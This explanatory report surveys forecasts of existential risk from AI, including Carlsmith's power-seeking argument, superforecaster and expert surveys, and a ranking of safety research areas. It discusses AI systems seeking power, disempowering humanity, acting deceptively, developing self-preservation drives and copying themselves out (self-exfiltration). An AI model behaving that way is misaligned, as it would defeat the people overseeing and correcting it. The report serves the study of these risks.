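| Total they stated | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad agree almost exactly on whether the systems will be possible by 2070 and on how bad permanent disempowerment would be. But the products of their probabilities for the six premises differ by a factor of about two million. The third premise accounts for a factor of 750, the fifth for 190, and the other four together for about 14.

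Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and doubted that people would lose power permanently. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult. He thought much of other people's optimism relied on "warning shots", smaller disasters that alert everyone to the danger in time, and he saw many ways that no useful warning might come.

The same two premises matter most in a less extreme comparison. Eli Lifland's total was 30%, about 74 times Ben Garfinkel's 0.4%. Lifland's number was five times Garfinkel's for the third premise and 2.7 times for the fifth. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power.

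Some reviewers mainly doubted other premises. An anonymous software engineer gave 80% to the third premise and 90% to the fifth, close to Kokotajlo's figures, but only 10% to the fourth, because the engineer thought warning shots would probably lead people to fix the problem before it did so much damage. The engineer's total was 2%. The philosopher David Wallace also ended up at about 2%, but mainly because he gave the first premise 10%.

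These reviews date from 2021 to 2023, and a reader who is now sure that such systems will exist by 2070 can replace the first number with 100%. Carlsmith's original 5% then becomes 8%, and Wallace's 2% becomes about 17%. This assumes their other answers would stay the same, but they might change, because there is less time to make systems safe if they arrive early.

### Superforecasters doubt the later steps

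The superforecasters' numbers come from an exercise by the company Good Judgment, which Carlsmith described in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The forecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and gave their final answers in May 2023.

Multiplying the respondents' medians for the first three premises gives 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three it gives 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%, and the fifth premise alone accounts for a factor of eight in that difference. The respondents were more convinced than he was that people would be able and motivated to build dangerous systems, and that safe ones would be much harder to build, but they didn't expect the dangerous systems to overpower humanity.

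The sixth premise is partly a question of values, so Carlsmith was unwilling to defer to forecasters on it. But if the forecasters had accepted his 95%, the product of their probabilities would still have been 0.5%, a tenth of his.

The result made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he didn't change his estimate much. The superforecasters' written arguments mostly hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on events so far in the future.

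### Does multiplying many steps make the total too low?

Kokotajlo gave a total of 65%, although his six numbers multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' stated total is five times the product of their medians. This may be partly because the product of several medians need not equal the median total, as with the scenario weights. That can't explain Kokotajlo's gap, since he is one person. He and some others suspected that the method pushes estimates down.

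People rarely give a step 97% or 99%, even when they have no specific reason to doubt it. If someone gives every step 80%, the product is 26% for six steps and 11% for ten. The total then depends on how many steps the author divides the argument into.

The steps also tend to succeed or fail together, and people may not allow for this. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world, a dangerous system gets deployed with 90% probability and, if deployed, escapes correction with 90% probability. In a careful world, both figures are 10%. Each step has a 50% chance overall, so someone who treats them as unrelated gets 25%. The right answer is 41%:

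0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

The deployment of a dangerous system is strong evidence that the world is the careless one, and it should raise the probability of the next step from 50% to 82%. That is a large adjustment to make by intuition, and Carlsmith's chain requires five of them.

A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. A company might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of the second premise, or deploy one that didn't even look safe. Carlsmith accepted that this made his product a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point or two. His report did not cover catastrophes in which AI obeys the wrong people. Lifland, who gave 30% for power-seeking AI, gave 35% to 40% for existential catastrophes involving AI in any way. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking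 AI* warned that an estimate for a narrow category can give readers a false sense of security if it appears without an estimate of the wider risk.

Nate Soares of MIRI, whose overall risk estimate was the highest of the twelve, praised the report as clear and well-reasoned in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. But he thought it should have multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival, not those needed for catastrophe. If survival takes five successes and each has an 80% chance, humanity has only a 33% chance of surviving. Someone who habitually answers "80%" at each step would therefore get a high estimate of the risk from Soares's framing rather than a low one.

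Carlsmith replied to the general worry about bias in forecasts with many steps by arguing that a forecast with few steps, or none, can hide how many things have to happen. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some events do require many conditions. He also tried a three-step version, giving 65% to the systems being possible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to the deployed systems causing an existential catastrophe, which again comes to about 5%. This is weak evidence against the bias, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent between versions.

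The short version is more useful for comparing him with Soares, who gave 85%, 95% and 95% to much the same three steps. Their estimates differ most, by a factor of nearly five, on what happens once the systems exist and alignment has proved difficult. Soares expected governments and companies to respond so poorly that humanity could fail even if alignment were not very hard. Both estimates use three steps, so the number of steps can't explain why one total is 5% and the other 77%.

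A fair test would ask a random half of a group for the probabilities of the six steps and the other half for only the total. The superforecasters' survey used a weaker test, asking each of them whether the product of their six probabilities differed from the number they would have given directly. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often see the world differently, and even a perfect test would not solve that problem. Soares, for example, did not give probabilities for all six steps and rearranged the argument into steps that made sense to him.

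### Which events would change their minds?

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute let the experts choose the steps. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would reduce the world's population below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that might happen by about 2030, 2050 and 2070, were at least 10% likely, and would change this estimate the most. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their idea led to one of the best questions.

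The team turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, many with exact conditions. One expert had imagined AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of some important part of life. The answer to the resulting question is "yes" if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze the savings of 1% of the population for a year, or keep 5% of adults in a democracy from voting in a national election.

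To measure a question's value, the team asked how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would be expected to remove. If *p* is the person's probability of extinction, then:

uncertainty = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

value = (uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer) ÷ uncertainty now

The average weights each answer by how likely the person thinks it is. A value of 100% would mean the answer settles the matter, and 0% would mean it makes no difference.

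Asking about an event that may well happen can be more valuable than asking about a very unlikely one, even if the unlikely event would change a forecast much more. If someone puts extinction at 10%, an event with a 50% chance of happening might raise their estimate to 15% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. The value of asking about that event is about 4.5%. Another event would raise their estimate to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening, so the value of asking about it is about 2.4%.

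After a quick screening, eleven concerned experts and eight sceptical superforecasters rated some of the questions. On average, the experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 17% and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. The cells below show the average probability of a "yes", the factor by which a "yes" would multiply the extinction estimate, and the question's value.

| Question | Deadline | Experts | Superforecasters |
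|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 37%; ×1.9; 1.3% | 16%; ×13; 3.6% |
| A leading company's AI system is found to have acted deceptively | 2030 | 66%; ×1.1; 0.9% | 32%; ×3.2; 1.0% |
| Specialists agree that a virus able to threaten extinction will be possible and cheap to make | 2030 | 25%; ×0.8; 0.2% | 39%; ×1.9; 1.4% |
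| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 54%; ×1.4; 3.0% | 38%; ×2.4; 1.6% |
| AI systems kill over a million people without anyone intending it, and the response is inadequate | 2050 | Not asked | 6%; ×23; 6.3% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 46%; ×1.5; 14.7% | 34%; ×0.8; 0.4% |

The experts would learn most from whether anyone had built an aligned and highly capable system by 2070. The superforecasters would learn almost nothing from this, and a "no" would slightly reassure them, perhaps because they would take it to mean that nobody had built such a capable system at all. The superforecasters would learn most from AI killing people. This fits their answers to Carlsmith's premises. Someone who thinks alignment is probably hard, but doubts that failures would lead to disempowerment, would learn much less from another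 failure of alignment than from a disaster that nobody manages to stop.

Only four to six experts and seven or eight superforecasters answered each question, and no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.6% in the first row. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it occurred. Many participants also struggled at first to give conditional forecasts that were consistent with their other answers.

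The new questions for 2030 would settle little, although the superforecasters found them about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. For the experts, the average value was 0.6% for questions with a 2030 deadline and 5.9% for later ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people from two opposed camps looked for questions that would narrow their disagreement. The best question with a deadline by 2030 was expected to close 1.2 percentage points, or about 5%, of the 22.7-point gap between the camps.

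None of the rated questions has reached its deadline, and the institute does not appear to have announced an answer to any of the 75. The earliest deadline is the end of 2026, for a question about AI systems writing review articles and commercial apps without human help. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public. In January 2025, the 16 people who had answered *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* put the chance of AI shutting people out of such parts of life at about 8%, well below the estimates from both groups in the table.

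The question about deception may already have been answered. The answer is "yes" if a leading company publicly reports that its own most advanced system behaved deceptively, and AI companies have since published safety tests that describe such behaviour. If those reports count, the superforecasters should by their own account have roughly tripled their estimates of the probability of extinction, while the experts should have barely changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggested surveying the participants again as the answers come in, to see whether they change their minds as much as they predicted.

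## Why do other expert groups give lower numbers, and has any group proved more accurate?

The median attendee at the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25%. Machine-learning authors gave lower estimates when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances was 5%, and the mean was 16%.

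Most of these authors still took the danger seriously. When asked separately about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Almost half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones did the same. But only about one in ten of all the authors gave 25% or more, so the summit's median attendee would be among the most worried tenth of machine-learning authors.

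AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", but it does not appear to have published them.

Superforecasters give the lowest numbers. Their best-known estimates come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while the tournament's AI specialists gave 3%.

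| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Tournament's AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |

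Part of the gap exists because the groups were asked about different outcomes. The superforecasters thought AI was between five and six times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill everyone, and neither question covered a takeover that leaves people alive. But the superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's argument in 2023 considered disempowerment, and their median total probability was still only 1%.

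Some forecasters give higher numbers. A reader commenting on the XPT summary pointed out that 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Another commenter guessed that Samotsvety had spent longer on the question and knew more about the technology, but noted that the tournament had a larger sample and rewarded its forecasters for accuracy.

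### Does studying the risk make people worry?

Safety researchers may give higher numbers because worried people are more likely to enter the field. The tournament's specialists and superforecasters also had different social circles. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meet-up, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Or safety researchers may be worried because they have studied the question. The machine-learning authors' answers provide some support for this. Authors who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues caution that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned. Even if the extra thought caused the whole difference, it would leave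 the typical author's estimate far below 25%.

A more dramatic comparison in the same paper can't be right. The paper reports that 71% of the authors who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But it also reports a median of 5% for both groups on that question. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median would be above 10%.

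*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compares safety researchers directly with other AI experts. Despite its title, it reports no probabilities. Field asked 111 people how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and how well they knew certain terms. Most were authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Here are the average answers to six of the statements:

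| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
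| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups disagreed most about whether people exaggerate the risk and whether an off switch would always work. They nearly agreed that advanced systems would try to preserve themselves. The superforecasters responded similarly to Carlsmith's argument, doubting its later steps most.

The averages in the first column probably come from only seven safety researchers. Field's percentages for each profession are consistent with a total of 86 people, including eight safety researchers, but every average in that column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that one of the eight didn't rate the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Replacing one or two of them could have changed the averages noticeably, but hardly enough to close a gap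 of nearly two points.

### Familiarity and concern

Field found that people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety tended to be more concerned. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew this term better were less inclined to think that others overstated the risks, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.23) and accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

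Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew the term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved system, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey can't establish this because it covers only a single point in time. Learning the arguments may have made people worry, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to seek them out.

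The few safety researchers in the sample could also have produced most of the correlation by themselves, because they know the terms and were less inclined than the others to think the risks overstated. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point scale for familiarity with instrumental convergence, these two differences alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the academics and engineers. Repeating the calculation without the safety researchers would show how much of the correlation remains.

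Knowing a term is also different from knowing the idea. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, yet 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation. (The study's abstract states that only 21% had heard of the term, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

Grace and colleagues asked 671 machine-learning authors to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

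A better test would give some people the arguments and see whether their views change. Field tried this on a small scale by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None of the readings had a clear effect. But only 87 people continued the survey after the readings, about 22 for each, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Respondents also spent only a few minutes on an excerpt, so the result may not apply to people who study the arguments in depth.

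An hour-long event at Harvard did change some minds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people estimated the risk before and after hearing Nate Soares argue that advanced AI would kill everyone and then answer a moderator's objections. The 15 people who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

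People who had already heard a lot about the arguments arrived with much the same estimates as newcomers. If exposure steadily increased worry, their estimates should have been higher. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so sceptics who knew the arguments and had rejected them probably did not attend. The event also had no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. It shows that newcomers can become more worried within an hour, but it does not show that years of study would have the same effect on a sceptic.

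### Four months of argument

The Persuasion Tournament was a longer test. Superforecasters and specialists discussed their reasons in teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. If the gap existed only because one side hadn't heard the other's case, it should have narrowed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. Some participants later recalled that many of their teammates hardly joined in, so the superforecasters may have heard less of the arguments than the tournament's length suggests.

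Karger and colleagues think both sides may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because forecasts about 2100 could not be proved wrong any time soon. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The difference between near and distant forecasts has a simpler explanation than bias, though. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far surpasses people should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

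The two groups also had different expectations of AI progress. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The question defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk more than quadrupled on the assumption that such AI would arrive by 2070. Four times 0.38% is still only about 1.5%, so their doubts about AI progress explain some of their optimism but not most of it.

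Superforecasters still think AI could cause serious harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven disaster by 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the general public.

This pattern fits the idea that the groups give different weight to speculative arguments. Superforecasters can estimate the chance of an accident that kills 50 people by starting from its many precedents. The argument that AI could cause extinction depends on reasoning about machines that did not exist in 2022. Such reasoning often goes wrong on short-range questions, which are the kind that earned superforecasters their reputation. The pattern also fits a more specific belief that killing every human would be extremely difficult.

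Safety researchers probably give higher numbers than everyone else in good part because worried people are more likely to join the field, although nobody has measured how much this matters. Studying the subject seems to have only a modest effect, judging by the data on machine-learning authors. Neither explains very well why people who spent months on the same questions, with access to each other's reasons, stayed so far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later collaboration between the two camps, the concerned side put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. One possible explanation is that the two sides differ in how much they trust an argument about something unprecedented, which could remain true however much information they share.

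### Who was right about AI progress?

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, including four about AI. Three were about standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

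| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The specialists gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are not independent. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the four factors would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

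Specialists in other subjects did not have the same advantage. Both they and the superforecasters overestimated progress in green technology, and the specialists were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may simply expect faster progress in their own subject than outsiders do, which would explain why they were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

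Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it was still no more accurate than assuming that trends would continue.

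The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. This is weak evidence either way, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and the participants differed little in accuracy.

Commenters on the XPT summary mentioned a different measure on which the optimists did better. For questions too distant to check, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The people who scored best on this measure gave the lowest probabilities of an AI catastrophe. But when most people give low estimates, anyone who gives a low estimate and assumes that others agree will score well. Reciprocal scoring is useful for encouraging honest effort, but it can't show that the majority is right.

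Worried forecasters can also be accurate about the near term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly about right. Comparing the accuracy of the worried members with that of the rest would be more informative.

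In 2022, machine-learning authors gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, they revised that date to 2047, but their median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment stayed at 5%. These answers are compatible because the extinction question had no deadline, but they show that a large change in expectations about AI progress may have little effect on people's estimates of the danger.

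### Newer panels expect more from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that by late 2025, AI's test results had outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by the spring of 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

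In May and June 2026, the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, in two scenarios. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| By the end of | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
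| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid version multiplies the risk over the century by five. Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still give very different totals, because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. That part of the disagreement will shrink by 2030, as it becomes clear which version was more accurate. The panellists also disagreed, as Carlsmith's reviewers had, about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act in time.

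Even the 10% figure for rapid progress is well below the summit's 25%, but the summit's figure also covers disempowerment and causes other than AI. Assuming rapid progress, the panel's median probability of a disaster of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%.

### Should these probabilities guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, and no tested theory from which to calculate its probability. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and they thought that putting a number on it makes it look more precise than it is. They also argued that a government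 should not restrict what people may do on the basis of a forecaster's hunch, because it owes them reasons they can examine.

A good record on other questions doesn't show that someone can estimate extinction risk accurately, because ordinary forecasting questions rarely test whether someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Nobody could compare the forecasts if humanity died out, and reaching 2100 unharmed would only slightly favour the lower ones. Someone who had put the risk at 0.38% gave that outcome a probability of 99.62%, and someone who had said 25% gave it 75%, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1.

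The best reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. AI Impacts argues that a decision to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on the size of its benefits and harms. If policymakers ignore the estimates of thousands of researchers, they will rely on someone else's guess, probably one that nobody has written down. The surveys also disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

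Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible, and the estimates can help to identify them. For example, if the risk of extinction is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, a measure that removed a tenth of it would have about a one in 2,600 chance of preventing extinction. With eight billion people alive, that would save three million lives on average, which would justify a great deal of spending on safety research or on testing AI systems.

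The superforecasters seem to have reasoned in a similar way. They considered extinction from AI very unlikely, and their estimate was one-eighth of the specialists', but both groups made AI a priority when asked where extra resources for reducing existential risks should go.

If the true risk is closer to the one in 30 million that members of the public gave after seeing examples of rare events, the same measure would save about 27 lives on average. Many ordinary health programmes would then be a better use of the money. Nobody has shown that the lower figure is more accurate, but it is still a good reason not to base a policy on one survey's median.

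The estimates are least helpful for deciding on drastic measures, such as stopping AI development for decades. People would lose medical and economic progress, which could be worthwhile if the risk is 25% but a serious mistake if it is 0.38%. AI Impacts itself considers the figures rough, and thinks the right response is often urgent further analysis rather than action based on the exact numbers.

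## Which technical research do specialists rate as most promising?

O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 specialists how severe the risks from AI are and how much anyone could do about them. The respondents favoured tests for dangerous abilities in AI models and tools for monitoring what AI systems do, and were less keen on theory. Most of the scores for individual research areas come from fewer than ten people. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and even rankings of dangers, are little help in deciding which safety work to fund. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, had experts judge how severe each risk was, but not how much anyone could do about it.

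### How the scoring worked

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical safety and security research into 20 categories and 105 areas, leaving out law, policy and the social effects of AI. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and read a short description of each area in them. They then rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first measured importance and stated that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second measured tractability and stated that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

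The team averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the two averages:

promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25, and an area that everyone felt neutral about would get 9. The 53 respondents gave 546 assessments, or about five per area. These are the top ten of the 76 areas that at least three people rated on both questions, with the number of raters in brackets:

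| Area | What researchers do | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | Predict which abilities models will gain as they grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | Test whether a model could help someone cause harm with such materials | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3. Deception and persuasion evaluations | Test how well a model can mislead or influence people and recognise its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
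| 4. Oversight and monitoring of agents | Build tools that track what AI systems do when they act on their own | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5. Cyber evaluations | Test how well a model can attack or defend computer systems | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6. Unmeasured or latent capabilities | Uncover harmful abilities that a model hides or has not yet shown | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
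| 7. Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | Measure how AI systems cooperate with or exploit one another | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8. Multi-agent security | Protect groups of interacting AI systems from attack | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9. Quantifying cyber threats | Estimate how much advanced AI adds to the danger of cyberattacks | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10. Managing conflicts between values | Work out what a system should do when values clash | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

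Checking whether interpretability methods are reliable came 13th, with a score of 17.5. "Control", which is research on how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, came 15th, with a score of 17. The three lowest scores, from 4.67 to 6.67, went to areas of deep-learning theory, the study of why neural networks learn as well as they do.

Scalable oversight ranked lower than its prominence might suggest. Its five areas placed between 32nd and 69th. The highest was debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. Yet O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to support "scalable oversight tools" within two years, citing high promise and strong consensus. They may have been thinking of agent monitoring, because the scores for scalable oversight itself don't support this advice.

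The list of the 15 most promising areas was supposed to include only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of them averaged below 4 on tractability. Applying the rule would replace them with the 16th and 19th areas, on communication between AI agents and on serving people with different values.

### How much depends on three raters

The first-placed area got a perfect importance score from only three people. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to about 18.4:

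(5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 3 × 4.25 ≈ 18.4

The area would then have come sixth, behind cyber evaluations. Sixteen people rated looking for hidden abilities, so the same change by one of them would have lowered its score by only half a point. But the scores are so close together that it would still have dropped from sixth place to joint eighth.

If four people rate an area and their answers typically vary by a point, chance alone can easily move its score by three points, which is almost the whole gap between second and fifteenth place. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

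Support for looking for hidden abilities is much more solid than its sixth place suggests. All 16 raters agreed or strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress, and 15 said the same about the area's importance, with one neutral. Only this combination of answers fits the averages and variances (measures of how far answers spread around the average) that the team published. But one respondent warned that it may be feasible to find abilities researchers already suspect, but much harder to find ones nobody has thought of.

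Some respondents also raised possible drawbacks of the top-rated research. One worried that research on predicting new abilities would also help people build more capable and dangerous systems, which could cancel out its safety benefits. Respondents also noted that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with ordinary surveillance, and wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control.

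### Important, but hard to advance with $10 million

O'Brien and colleagues also listed nine areas that scored at least 4 on importance but much lower on tractability.

| Area | What researchers do | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | Restrict who and what can reach a model's weights, the numbers that training produces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Supply chain integrity | Check that nobody has tampered with the hardware or software | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) |
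| Mechanistic understanding of reasoning | Find out how language models reason internally | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| Preventing self-exfiltration | Stop a model from copying itself to other computers or leaking its own details | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Weight security and key management | Encrypt weights and protect the keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
| Confidential computing | Run models in sealed-off hardware that keeps their weights secret | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
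| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | Find malicious changes to a model or its training data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Get a model to reveal what it knows but does not report | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | Use weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones, by splitting tasks into parts that people can check | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |

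Six of the nine are about security. The team describes these areas as not tractable at this scale, which is a bit too strong. An answer of 3 is neutral, and only two of the nine averaged below 3. On average, the raters were unsure whether $10 million would achieve much.

The ranking would be different for a donor with more money who could wait longer for results. Access control, supply chain integrity and confidential computing are among the ten areas with the highest importance scores, but they came 44th, 41st and 23rd for promise. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes on this kind of security over two to five years, and think governments are best placed to fund them.

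### Where the raters disagreed most

| Area | Variance, importance | Variance, tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.63 (12) | 2.97 (12) |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 2.95 (7) | 2.17 (6) |
| Data-centre security | 2.14 (7) | 2.29 (7) |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 1.30 (5) | 2.70 (5) |
| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 1.95 (7) | 1.95 (7) |

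Raters' answers varied least on looking for hidden abilities, where the variance was below 0.4 for both questions. If half the raters had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, the variance would have been between 4 and 5.

Specialists disagreed most about research on designing AI systems that people can prove are safe. It ranked 45th, with an average tractability rating of 3.33, but few of its twelve raters gave middling answers. The published figures fit only one set of answers, in which five raters strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress and three strongly disagreed.

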